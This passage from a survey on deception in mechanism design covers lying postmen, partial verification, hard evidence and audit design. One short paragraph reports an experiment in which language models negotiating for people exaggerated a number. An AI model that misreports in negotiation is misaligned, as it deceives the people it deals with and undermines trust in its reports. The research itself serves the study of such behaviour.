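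Under mixed deals the same lie backfires. The formula gives A a 3/8 chance of making the round, down from 1/2. But whenever B makes it, A still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. A's average walk is

3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25,

so its utility is 3.75, slightly less than if it had told the truth. The lottery does not make the lie any easier to discover, but it removes the gain.

### An invented letter

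In the second example, two mailboxes are in opposite directions from the post office, at distances of 1 and 2. Both agents have a letter for each mailbox, so each would walk 6 units alone. Under pure deals, one agent goes to the near mailbox and has a utility of 4, and the other goes to the far one and has a utility of 2. A coin toss decides who goes where, so each has an expected utility of 3.

A can do better by claiming to have another letter, for an address 3 units beyond the near mailbox. B will not agree to go there, since the trip would take 8 units and B's own work takes only 6. The agents therefore send A to the near side and B to the far side. A walks only to the near mailbox and back, for a utility of 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the invented letter a *phantom*, a task that does not exist and that the liar cannot produce. The lie is safe under pure deals because B never handles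 the letter and cannot tell whether A delivered it.

Under an all-or-nothing deal, A's declared work of 12 units gives it a 3/4 chance of making the round. In the remaining quarter of cases, B has to deliver everything and asks for the letter, which A cannot hand over, so the same lie now has a 25 percent chance of being detected. In this example, the lie would leave A worse off even without a penalty, because A makes the real 6-unit round three times in four and its utility falls from 3 to 1.5.

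### The 1989 theorem and its exceptions

Zlotkin and Rosenschein concluded that if the agents always settle on the all-or-nothing deal, no lie is both safe and beneficial. They assumed that each agent can verify whether the other has delivered the letters it took over, and that a false declaration can be discovered only during the negotiation. An unlimited penalty for exposed lies deters any lie that might be discovered, so honest declarations are then an equilibrium. This is meant to hold even if one agent already knows which letters the other has.

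The liar benefits from the assumption about when lies are discovered. In the circular road example, an agent that is supposed to have nothing left to deliver sets off towards a mailbox, which anyone watching the road would notice. A designer who can observe the deliveries as well as the negotiation can therefore make some hidden tasks discoverable without changing the kind of deal.

The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose five mailboxes surround the post office, each 1 unit away in its own direction. A has letters for all five and B has letters for two of them, so A would walk 10 units alone and B would walk 4. If both are honest, A makes the whole round with probability 0.8 and has a utility of 2. But A can safely hide its letter for one of the mailboxes they share, which lowers the probability to 0.7. A then walks 10 units with probability 0.7 and 2 units with probability 0.3, or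 7.6 on average, so its utility rises to 2.4.

In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) published a proof that hiding tasks never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals. One step is valid only if the liar's own tasks require no more work than the other agent's. The result holds when the two have equal work, as in the earlier examples, but an agent with more work can sometimes gain by hiding tasks.

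On star-shaped maps like this one, A gains on average by hiding a letter for a mailbox that B also has to visit if A is more likely than not to be sent there anyway. In the example, the chance is 70 percent. Suppose a trip to the mailbox and back takes *w* units. Hiding the letter lowers A's declared work by *w* but doesn't change the length of the joint round, so the declared saving falls by *w* and A's half of it by *w*/2. The deal therefore gives A *w*/2 less walking on average. However, A has to walk an extra *w* units to deliver the hidden letter whenever the deal sends B to that mailbox.

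The same rule is relevant to a 1989 conjecture by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, who expected their theorem to hold for all mixed deals, not only all-or-nothing ones. Their paper's conclusion states the theorem without that restriction. But *The case of the lying postman* (1993) contradicted the conjecture, reporting that hiding letters can be beneficial under mixed deals.

The conjecture is false even when both agents have the same letters. The map with one near and one far mailbox is a simple counterexample. If A hides its letter for the near mailbox, it declares 4 units of work against B's 6, and two lotteries tie. In one, A goes to the near mailbox with probability 1, where it can deliver the hidden letter with no extra work, and its utility is 4. In the other, the all-or-nothing deal, A's utility is 2.67. If the agents choose between the two at random, A's expected utility is 3.33, compared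 with 3 if it is honest.

The 1996 article's own example is less conclusive. It has six mailboxes. Hiding a letter raises the liar's utility from 4 to 4.5 under one of the tied deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that the all-or-nothing deal would give the liar less than 4, but that the liar still gains on average across the two deals. However, 20 other divisions of the letters tie with these. If the agents choose at random among all 22, the liar's expected utility is only 3.83, so it would do better to tell the truth.

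### Decoys

A liar may be able to produce an invented task on demand. If B asks for the letter, A can write one and hand it over in an envelope. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such a task a *decoy*. Unlike a phantom, a decoy is always safe, even under an all-or-nothing deal. How easily an agent can make one depends on the setting. An agent can easily write an unnecessary database query, for example, but an unnecessary shipment of goods may be expensive.

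The example uses a loop road 7 units long, with the post office and six mailboxes spaced 1 unit apart. B has letters for the first two mailboxes and A has letters for the other four. A shortcut 2 units long leads from the post office to the third mailbox, with a seventh mailbox halfway along it. Using the shortcut, A can deliver its own letters in 6 units. B needs 4 units for its letters, and one trip around the loop delivers everything in 7. If both are honest, A makes the trip for both of them with probability 9/14, and each has a utility of 1.5.

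Now A claims to have a letter for the seventh mailbox. Its declared work is still 6 units, because it passes that mailbox on its own route, but the joint round would need a detour and now appears to take 9 units. A's chance of having to make the joint round falls to 11/18, and when it does, it skips the decoy letter and walks only 7 units, so its utility rises to 1.72. B's utility falls to 0.5, because B walks the full 9 units when it makes the round.

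Even an unlimited penalty has no effect on this lie, because B never detects it. If A could not produce the letter, B would ask for it and not receive it 39 percent of the time, and a fine of 0.6 would make the lie unprofitable.

A also needs to know very little about B. In the formula for *p*, the agent with more work has a probability above one half, and the excess shrinks as *C* grows. An agent that knows only that it has more work than the other can therefore add decoys along its own route. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that under all-or-nothing deals this may benefit the liar and never harms it. The 1989 paper considered only hidden and phantom letters, and the 1996 article restates the theorem with the added condition that agents cannot manufacture tasks.

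### Which lies pay in which settings

The decoy works because the seventh mailbox adds 2 units to the joint round and nothing to A's own route. Not every setting allows such a decoy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein classified settings by how costs combine, writing *c*(*X*) for the cost of carrying out a set of tasks *X*.

A setting is *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

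*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*).

The postmen problem is subadditive on any map, because an agent can always walk one route and then the other. This would no longer be true if the postmen did not have to return to the post office. If two mailboxes were on opposite sides of the post office, each 1 unit away, reaching either one would take 1 unit of walking, but reaching both would take 3.

A setting is *concave* if adding tasks to a set never creates more work than adding the same tasks to a smaller set contained in it. Database queries and the postmen problem on maps without loops are concave, but the road with the shortcut is not.

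In a *modular* setting, the only savings come from tasks that appear in both sets:

*c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*).

Sending faxes is modular if each connection has a fixed price and an agent can send any number of faxes once connected. Two agents save money only on destinations they share. The postmen problem is also modular on a star-shaped map with the post office at the centre. Every modular setting is concave, and every concave setting is subadditive.

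The table shows whether an agent can ever benefit from lying in a negotiation between two agents. It follows Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results, except in the row for hiding under all-or-nothing deals. They give "no" there for all three settings, but the example with five mailboxes shows that an agent with more work can gain by hiding a task.

| Deal | Lie | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
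| Pure | Hidden task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pure | Phantom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pure | Decoy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed | Hidden task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | Phantom | Not with a large enough penalty | No | No |
| Mixed | Decoy | Yes | No | No |
| All-or-nothing | Hidden task | Only if the liar's tasks cost more | Only if the liar's tasks cost more | Only if the liar's tasks cost more |
| All-or-nothing | Phantom | Not with a large enough penalty | No | No |
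| All-or-nothing | Decoy | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" means the lie benefits the agent in at least one case, but not necessarily in most. On the circular road, for instance, hiding a letter benefits the agent under pure deals but not under mixed ones.

In concave settings, lotteries make invented tasks unprofitable even without a penalty. An invented task raises the liar's declared cost at least as much as it raises the cost of the joint round, so the declared saving and the other agent's half of it stay the same or grow. But the lie cannot increase the real saving, so any gain for the other agent comes out of the liar's share. The road with the shortcut is not concave, and there the decoy reduces the declared saving from 3 to 1 and the other agent's half from 1.5 to 0.5.

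Hidden tasks are harder to prevent, since hiding a task can benefit an agent under every kind of deal. All-or-nothing deals come closest to preventing it, but the agent that has more work still has a reason to lie, and one agent has to do everything. A designer who needs the work done quickly may prefer to divide it between the agents and find another way to check the tasks they declare.

### More than two agents

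In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended the analysis to groups that share their tasks and divide the savings equally, and reported the same pattern of results as for two agents. In their three-agent examples, a phantom letter raises the liar's utility from 5.33 to 6 under pure deals, and a decoy on the road with the shortcut raises it from 2.33 to about 2.6 under all-or-nothing deals. Under mixed deals, hiding a letter raises it from 6.67 to 6.96 on average.

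A larger group can make hiding tasks more attractive. When the declared saving falls by *w*, each of *n* agents bears only *w*/*n* of the loss. On a star-shaped map, hiding a letter for a mailbox that another agent must also visit therefore benefits the liar if its chance of going there anyway is above 1/*n*. If a third agent with the same two letters as B joins the example with five mailboxes, A's utility under an all-or-nothing deal is 2.67 if it is honest and 3.2 if it hides a shared letter, so the gain from lying rises from 0.4 to 0.53.

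Dividing the savings equally can also break up the group. In one of Yagodnick and Rosenschein's examples, two agents have identical letters and a third has a letter for somewhere else. The first two could save 8 units by cooperating. If the third joins, the total saving is still 8, but an equal split gives the first two only 5.33 between them, so they would rather leave the third out.

Agents can instead divide the savings according to the *Shapley value*, which gives each agent the average of what it would add to the group over all the orders in which the agents could join. In concave settings, no subgroup then gains by leaving. Yagodnick and Rosenschein conclude that lying benefits an agent in the same settings as under all-or-nothing deals with equal shares. With two agents, both methods give the same division, so the exception for hidden tasks also applies here.

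Decoys are riskier for the liar under the Shapley value than under equal shares. On the road with the shortcut, an honest agent expects to walk 2.83 units. One decoy reduces this to 2.72, but a second raises it to 2.98. Under equal shares, an agent can use decoys safely if it knows that its tasks require more walking than the average of the others'. Under the Shapley value, the result also depends on how far each possible subgroup would have to walk, which the liar may not know. This uncertainty might deter a cautious agent from lying, but honesty is still not always the best choice.

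### Conflicting goals and language models

The postmen can always ignore each other and deliver their own letters, but other agents may have goals that interfere. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) considered agents that rearrange blocks and may want different final arrangements. They examined how the opportunities for deception differ when the agents can cooperate, have to compromise or are in conflict, and found that lying is sometimes beneficial.

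Language models that negotiate for people may behave differently from these idealised agents. In the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, language models exaggerated a number. The experiment varied the size of the bias but gave the listener no way to check the number, so it does not show whether language models misreport less when the other side might find out.

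## When some lies cannot be told: partial verification and hard evidence

In many settings, agents cannot make certain false reports, which often lets a designer sort them by type without fining anyone. A postman could claim to have a letter that didn't exist, but he could not hand it over. Someone who reaches a clinic at nine can wait outside and pretend to have arrived at ten, but not at eight. A person with heavy debts and no job would struggle to imitate a wealthy borrower.

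### Partial verification

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave each type *t* a set *M*(*t*) of reports that it can make. The set includes the truth and may include some lies but not others, so economists call this setting *partial verification*. It is an extreme case of the detection probabilities discussed earlier, because any lie in *M*(*t*) is safe and any other lie is certain to fail.

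Much depends on whether the sets satisfy the *nested range condition*. If type *t* can claim to be type *t*′, then *t* must also be able to make every claim that *t*′ can make:

if *t*′ ∈ *M*(*t*), then *M*(*t*′) ⊆ *M*(*t*).

The condition holds when agents can hide good qualities but not fake them. A programmer with five certificates can pass for someone with three by showing only three, and can therefore pass for anyone that person could pass for. The condition fails when agents can exaggerate a little but not a lot.

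Suppose a buyer grades suppliers from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), and each supplier can claim only its true grade or the next one up. The sets of grades that suppliers can claim are then *M*(1) = {1, 2}, *M*(2) = {2, 3} and *M*(3) = {3}. Each supplier gets either no contract (*x*) or a contract (*y*). Every supplier prefers *y*, but the buyer wants to give contracts only to grades 2 and 3.

No truthful mechanism can do this. If a report of 2 brings a contract, suppliers of grade 1 will report 2. In fact, a truthful mechanism cannot favour better suppliers at all. Grade 2 must do at least as well as grade 3, or it would report 3, and grade 1 must do at least as well as grade 2. But the buyer gets exactly what it wants by giving contracts only to suppliers that report 3:

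| True grade | Possible reports | Best report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | *x* |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | *y* |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | *y* |

The best design here requires suppliers of grade 2 to lie and claim to be grade 3. The lie doesn't harm the buyer, because the buyer knows that a report of 3 may come from either grade and wants to treat both the same way.

The revelation principle fails in this example because its proof depends on replacing each type's message with an honest report. Suppliers of grade 1 cannot send "3" but can send "2", so replacing the message "3" with an honest report of "2" no longer keeps them out. Green and Laffont proved that the revelation principle holds under partial verification exactly when the nested range condition does.

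Such a design penalizes honest people. A grade 2 supplier that tells the truth gets no contract, even though the buyer would like to give it one. Laske's experiment suggests that this might happen often.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restores the revelation principle by separating what agents say from what they have to show. Anyone can claim to have $20, but only someone who has it can produce it. The buyer can ask each supplier for its true grade and tell it which document to produce. A supplier of grade 2 says so, produces the document for grade 3 and gets the contract. A supplier of grade 1 could also say "2", but it could not produce the document. If the document for grade 3 is itself misleading, such as a flattering set of accounts, the grade 2 supplier states its grade truthfully but still has to produce a misleading document.

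This solution requires a buyer who can insist on a particular document. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* that such control is valuable in general. Strausz notes that it may be too coercive for some settings, since many legal systems recognise a right to remain silent. If every type dislikes some outcome, such as a large fine, the designer can achieve the same results by imposing that outcome on anyone who sends an unwanted message.

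The failure of the revelation principle also makes good designs hard to find. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) proved in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the principle fails, so no known method is fast on all large cases. This is true even with two outcomes that all types rank the same way, as in the supplier example.

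When the revelation principle does hold and all types value the outcomes alike, the problem becomes much easier. A mechanism is then truthful if each type does at least as well as every type it can imitate. Zhang and colleagues represent these requirements as a network. Each permitted way of cutting the network in two corresponds to a truthful mechanism, and the weight of the cut is the designer's loss. Standard algorithms quickly find the cut with the least weight. If types value the outcomes differently, finding the best truthful mechanism without lotteries is again NP-hard, even with only three outcomes.

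### Replacing payments

The radar buyer had to leave the low-cost firm $20 million of profit to get an honest report. Limits on lying can sometimes secure honest reports without payments. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, ask how few false reports a designer must rule out to achieve this. They call a false report *harmless* if it never gets the agent a better outcome, by the agent's own preferences, than honesty would, so the designer only needs to check for the others.

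One of their examples, from earlier work by Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, is a government allocating licences to sell goods in various cities. If it charged nothing and gave each licence to the firm that reported the highest value, every firm would exaggerate. But a firm can profit from a city only if it has goods to sell there. If the government can check that the winner has enough stock, firms can no longer overstate their values, and understating them only makes a firm less likely to win. When each firm wants just one particular set of cities, this check can replace payments for every allocation rule that payments could make truthful.

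The check is no longer enough when a firm would accept either of two sets. Suppose firm 1 wants one city and values city A at 10 and city B at 8, while firm 2 wants only A and values it at 9. The government maximizes total value by giving B to firm 1 and A to firm 2. If firm 1 claims that B is worth nothing to it, the government gives it A instead. Firm 1 gains by understating a value, and inspecting its stock would not reveal the lie. With payments, the government could charge firm 1 for A the 9 that firm 2 loses, and firm 1 would prefer B.

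Partial verification can also help where payments alone are not enough. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, show that ruling out some false reports may allow fully efficient trade between a buyer and a seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this impossible when no false reports are ruled out.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, study an organisation that has to choose one project on the advice of someone with their own preferences, such as a hiring committee that favours sociable programmers. If the adviser can say anything and the payoffs from different projects are unrelated, the organisation can do no better than choosing at random. If there are two projects and the adviser can undersell but not oversell them, the best rule makes one project the default and allows the other only if its proven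 profit reaches a cutoff. The adviser then picks whichever allowed project they prefer.

When the adviser's tastes are unrelated to profit, the best cutoff is the average profit. If profits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the organisation earns 0.5625 on average with this cutoff, compared with 0.5 from a random choice and 0.667 if it knew both profits. Requiring proof recovers a little over a third of what the organisation loses by not knowing the profits.

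### Hard evidence and unravelling

A certificate is *hard evidence* if only someone who has the qualification can show it. Such evidence can often prove that someone has a qualification but not that they lack it. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives the example of a pianist who can prove her skill by playing a sonata. Someone who cannot play has no way to prove it, because a good pianist could also bang on the keys.

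With hard evidence, an agent may be unable to lie but can still stay silent. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence may not help. Suppose sellers offer goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would do better to show their proof. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have quality 1, 2 or 3 and would pay 2, so the seller with quality 3 would also show its proof. Buyers would then pay a silent seller only 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 would do the same. Only the seller with quality 1 would stay silent, and buyers would pay it 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Buyers learn every seller's quality even though the sellers want only a high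 price and nobody threatens them with a fine.

The argument also covers vague evidence. If a seller proves only that its quality is at least 3, buyers protect themselves by assuming the worst the evidence allows, which Milgrom called scepticism, and pay 3. A seller with quality 5 therefore has reason to prove that its quality is 5.

Unravelling requires buyers who respond to every increase in the quality they expect. Suppose the price is fixed at 2.5 and the buyer decides only whether to buy. The average quality is 3, so the buyer may buy from every silent seller. The seller with quality 5 then gains nothing by proving it, and the buyer sometimes ends up with a good worth 1. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that there is also an equilibrium with sceptical buyers, in which sellers with quality 3 or more prove it and the others sell nothing.

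### Missing and costly evidence

Silence is more ambiguous when some sellers have no proof of their quality, a case Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose half the sellers at every quality level have no proof, and buyers cannot tell which ones. Let *v*\* be the price buyers pay a seller who shows no proof. Sellers with proof show it if their quality is above *v*\*, so the silent sellers are those without proof and those hiding a quality below *v*\*. The price *v*\* must equal the average quality of this whole group.

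The solution is a price for silence of about 2.57. Of every ten sellers, five have no proof and an average quality of 3. Two more have proof of quality 1 or 2 and hide it, so the average over these seven is 18/7. Sellers who can prove a quality of 3, 4 or 5 do so. The price for silence falls as proof becomes more common. If 90 percent of sellers have proof, it is about 1.71, and only sellers with quality 1 hide their proof.

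The sellers who hide a bad result have said nothing false, but they deceive buyers in Sobel's sense. If they say they never had a test done, they tell a safe lie, because buyers cannot check whether a result exists. Honest sellers bear part of the cost, since one with quality 5 and no proof receives 2.57.

Selective silence can also change what agents do before they report. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a manager who cares only about the current share price. One project makes the firm worth 4 for certain, and another makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. The manager has, say, a one-in-four chance of obtaining proof of the result. If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at 4. A manager who secretly chooses the risky one can show proof of a 6 and hide proof of a 0, which gives an expected price of 4.25. Investors anticipate this, so the safe project cannot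 be the equilibrium choice. The manager takes the risky project, and the firm is worth 3 on average instead of 4. In their general model, the loss never exceeds half of the firm's best possible expected value, but it can come arbitrarily close.

Another obstacle is cost. Sellers may have to pay for an audit, or the evidence may reveal a recipe or a customer list, although cryptographic proofs can sometimes keep these secret. In the earlier case where every seller can prove its quality, suppose that doing so costs 1.25. If all sellers are silent at first, those with quality 5 come forward first, followed by those with quality 4. Buyers then pay 2 for a silent seller's product, while a seller with quality 3 would keep only 1.75 after paying for the proof, so unravelling stops. In another equilibrium, sellers with quality 3 also prove it, but those with qualities 1 and 2 still stay silent. A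 cost of 0.4 would not stop unravelling, since a seller with quality 2 would keep 1.6 after proving it, more than the 1.5 that buyers would pay if it stayed silent.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat missing evidence and costly evidence as one problem. In their model, each sender privately knows its own cost of disclosure. The usual costly-disclosure model is the special case in which every sender has the same cost, and Dye's model is the one in which the cost is either zero or infinite. They also show that full disclosure can occur even when the cost is positive, for instance when very bad outcomes are common enough that silence would be disastrous. Their model fits company earnings forecasts better than a model with a single fixed cost, which cannot explain why managers volunteer so much bad news.

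A seller may also lack the time to prove everything. Suppose a product has three numbered features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller has time to demonstrate only one. If buyers expect to see the first good feature on the list, they infer from a demonstration of the second that the first is bad. They then expect 2 good features in total after seeing the first, 1.5 after the second and 1 after the third. The seller therefore has reason to show the earliest good feature, and buyers learn more than they would from a good feature picked at random.

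A random request can go further. A panel might want to pay $1 to pianists who can play both classical music and blues, but have time to hear only one piece from each. It can ask candidates what they can play, then toss a coin to choose the style. Someone who plays only classical music but claims both has a 50 percent chance of failing. With a $10 fine for failure, the false claim loses $4.50 on average, and any fine above $1 would deter it. Candidates who can play both risk no fine. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this use of random requests in 2004.

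### Whether it helps to commit in advance

The party judging the evidence might try to get a better result by announcing a harsh rule beforehand. In the example where half the sellers have no proof, a buyer could promise to pay only 1 for silence. Every seller with proof of a higher quality would then show it, but the buyer would also pay only 1 to every seller without proof.

Suppose the buyer wants the price to match the quality and loses the square of any difference. Its average loss depends on the promised price:

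| Price promised for silence | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 |
| 2.57 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.50 |

The buyer's best promise is to pay 2.57, the same as without a promise. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Evidence Games*. In their model, an agent who always wants the highest reward chooses which evidence to disclose. Under certain conditions on the evidence and the judge's preferences, a judge who picks the reward after seeing the evidence does as well as one who commits to a rule in advance. Hart and colleagues also assume that the truth has a slight advantage, so an agent who would get the same reward either way reveals everything. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome without that assumption, by ruling out equilibria that groups of sender types could profitably abandon together.

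How much commitment helps depends on the judge's preferences. In an example by Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent's type is a number from 1 to 1,000, and every type except 1,000 can prove its number. The judge gains only if its estimate is exactly right, and 1,000 is twice as likely as any other number. Without commitment, the judge's best guess about a silent agent is 1,000. Every agent wants that estimate, so nobody shows evidence and the judge is right 2 times in 1,001. A judge who commits to treating silence as 0 is right 999 times in 1,001. Unlike the buyer who loses the square of the error, this judge loses little by being very wrong about the one type that cannot prove its number.

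Commitment adds nothing if, under the best committed rule, the judge doesn't care how agents choose between responses they like equally. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this result covers decisions to accept or reject, as long as every type strictly prefers one of the two. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) proves the result under a weaker condition and gives an example with evidence where commitment does help, because the types differ in how much they value each outcome.

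Real people depart from the theory here as well. In *Evidence Games*, which shares its main title with the paper by Hart and colleagues, Osun and Ozbay tested a simple game of this kind in an experiment and found that commitment did have value. They attribute this to an aversion to lying. According to a summary by the consulting firm Bates White, lying-averse agents may share unfavourable evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a judge who can commit in advance can design the rewards accordingly. In the experiment, commitment raised the agents' rewards and made the judges' evaluations more accurate.

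### Checkable detail in interviews

In an interview, a speaker can lie freely but can also choose how easy the story is to check. Psychologists use this choice in the *Verifiability Approach*, which judges a statement by how many checkable details it contains. A detail counts if it describes something done with or witnessed by an identifiable person, or recorded by technology. Liars want to include such details because detailed stories are more convincing, but each one makes them more likely to be caught.

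Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) report in *Lie detection* that judgments based on the Verifiability Approach are right about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for judgments based on behaviour such as facial expressions. Liars can learn to imitate an honest smile. Telling speakers how the approach works makes it more accurate, because truth-tellers then add more checkable details than liars do.

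Ioannidis and colleagues model a suspect who gives either a precise or a vague statement to a judge. The judge can convict, acquit, or first pay for an investigation, which is more reliable when the statement is precise. A suspect who is convicted after their statement fails the check receives an extra penalty for obstruction. In the most informative equilibrium, innocent suspects are always precise, while guilty ones are sometimes vague. The judge convicts everyone who is vague and investigates some of the precise statements.

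Suppose half of all suspects are innocent, and the judge considers a wrongful conviction twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. An investigation costs a tenth of what the judge loses by acquitting a guilty suspect. The extra penalty is measured in multiples of the ordinary sentence. Their formulas then give:

| Reliability of a check | Extra penalty | Guilty suspects who give a precise statement | Precise statements investigated |
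|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 71% | 63% |
| 80% | 3 | 71% | 31% |
| 90% | 1 | 38% | 56% |

Tripling the penalty does not change how often guilty suspects lie. The earlier deterrence condition assumed a fixed chance of discovery, but this judge investigates only when it seems worthwhile. If a harsher penalty made guilty suspects give fewer precise statements, the judge would stop investigating such statements, and lying would become safe again. In equilibrium, the judge responds to a harsher penalty by investigating less. The penalty only has to exceed a minimum, which is a quarter of the ordinary sentence when checks are 80 percent reliable. More reliable checks reduce lying because they make the judge willing to investigate even when fewer of the precise statements are false.

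In the model, an innocent suspect always has checkable details to offer. In practice, an innocent person who spent the evening at home alone may have none, like Dye's seller without proof, and a judge who convicts everyone who is vague would convict this person too.

A right to silence gives suspects some protection, since it forbids the judge to treat a vague statement as evidence of guilt. Ioannidis and colleagues found that suspects' statements can still be informative under such a right. However, the obstruction penalty no longer helps make them informative, so the judge depends even more on reliable checks.

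## Which reports to inspect when inspection is costly

Checking a report takes time and money, so an inspector usually leaves some reports unchecked, and agents choose their reports with this in mind. Economists have worked out which reports to check when the reports concern loans, taxes, prizes or votes. Most of their answers assume that the inspector follows its announced plan even when it expects everyone to be honest.

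### Loans and audits of low profits

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) analyzed a contract in which one party sees a project's result and the other must pay for an audit to learn it. Suppose a shop is equally likely to make a profit of $20,000, $60,000 or $100,000. The owner sees the profit, and the lender can learn it by paying $6,000 for an audit.

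All reports that do not lead to an audit must require the same repayment, because otherwise the owner would always choose the one with the lowest. A report that leads to an audit must cost the owner less than this fixed repayment, or the owner would avoid the audit and pay the fixed sum. The contract therefore resembles a loan. The owner owes, say, $50,000 and pays it when the profit is $60,000 or $100,000. When the profit is $20,000, the owner defaults, and the lender audits the shop and takes the $20,000. An owner with $60,000 cannot gain by claiming $20,000, because the audit would reveal the rest. After paying for audits, the lender receives $38,000 on average.

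Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so the best contract also contains some insurance. If the lender doesn't mind risk and every audit costs the same, the borrower keeps the same amount in every audited case, however bad the result. The model also offers an explanation for insurance deductibles, which is that verifying a small loss costs more than the cover is worth.

The lender can do better by auditing at random. Suppose an owner caught lying loses the whole profit. An owner with a $60,000 profit keeps $10,000 after reporting honestly and $40,000 after claiming $20,000 without being caught. If the lender audits three-quarters of the low reports, lying also yields $10,000 on average, so the owner gains nothing by it. An owner with $100,000 has even less reason to lie. The lender makes a quarter fewer audits and now receives $38,500. Townsend recognised that this was a serious objection to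 his explanation of debt, which considers only contracts in which the lender either always or never audits a given report.

### Random audits and refunds for honesty

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied how to collect money from people whose wealth the collector cannot see. The collector might be a tax office, or a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. It can take no more than a person owns, which rules out enormous fines. In their example, half the people have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. If the collector can return a payment after an audit but cannot add a reward, the plan that raises the most revenue is:

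| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

A person caught lying loses everything. Someone with a wealth of 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. If they claimed 2, they would keep 1 in the 80 percent of cases without an audit, an average of 0.8. If they claimed 1, they would keep 2 in the 40 percent of cases without an audit, which also averages 0.8. Someone with a wealth of 2 keeps 0.4 on average whether they tell the truth or claim 1. Nobody gains by lying, and the collector earns 1.1 per person after paying for the audits, compared with 1 under the best plan without random audits.

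Low reports get the most audits because people gain by understating their wealth. The highest report needs no audit because nobody wants to overstate their wealth. An honest person with a wealth of 2 pays all of it and gets it all back if audited, so honest people want to be audited. The refund deters lying because a liar can never collect it. Increasing both the payment and the refund can keep an honest person's average payment the same while making a false report cost more.

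If the collector could add rewards to the refunds, it could audit only 1 percent of the people who report 2 and give a prize of 47.5 to each one it finds honest. Revenue would approach 1.125 as the audits became rarer and the prizes larger. Border and Sobel limit the size of the prizes because at some point people would stop believing they would be paid.

These results assume that people don't mind risk. If people do mind it, refunds for honesty are still useful, but it is generally inefficient to take everything from some honest people and nothing from others. The plan is also hard on the poor, because if it audits anyone at all, it takes everything from those with the least.

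Concentrating audits on low reports can also favour more profitable firms. If a tax office can afford to audit only reports below some cutoff, a firm with much higher profits can report profits at the cutoff and avoid an audit. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) shows that combining costly audits of profits with checks against other data can reduce this bias by extending enforcement to more profitable firms.

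### Awarding a prize without payments

An organisation that awards a grant or a job often cannot charge applicants or fine them. The worst it can do to a liar is refuse the prize. Suppose that an applicant who reports quality *s* wins with probability *p*(*s*), and that the organisation checks the report with probability *q*(*s*). An honest applicant who passes a check wins, and a liar who is caught gets nothing. A false report of *s*′ therefore succeeds only when it wins without a check, which has probability *p*(*s*′) − *q*(*s*′). Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, write the condition for truth-telling as

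*p*(*s*) ≥ *p*(*s*′) − *q*(*s*′) for all *s* and *s*′.

If the weakest report wins with probability 0.2 and the strongest with probability 1, the organisation must check the strongest with probability 0.8. If it checked with probability only 0.7, a weak applicant could raise their chance from 0.2 to 0.3 by lying.

A given lie is worth the same to every applicant, because the right-hand side does not depend on the applicant's true quality. The applicant with the lowest chance of winning by telling the truth therefore gains the most from lying, so a rule that deters this applicant from lying also deters the others. Raising the weakest applicant's chance from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the organisation check the strongest report with probability 0.7, but it would also give the prize to weak applicants more often.

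The home-exam rule of Meir and colleagues involves the same tradeoff, since a higher minimum grade means fewer checks. The teacher doesn't need to know the students' abilities in advance, because she can set each student's minimum from the other students' reports. This adds at most 1/*n* to the average overgrading in a class of *n* and requires no extra checks.

Meir and colleagues also applied their rule to the 2013 American tax brackets. A tax office that could take a cheater's whole income would have to audit 30 percent of people to collect all taxes in full. Capping the tax rate at 25 percent would reduce the share audited to 14.6 percent and lower the average tax rate by 0.3 percentage points.

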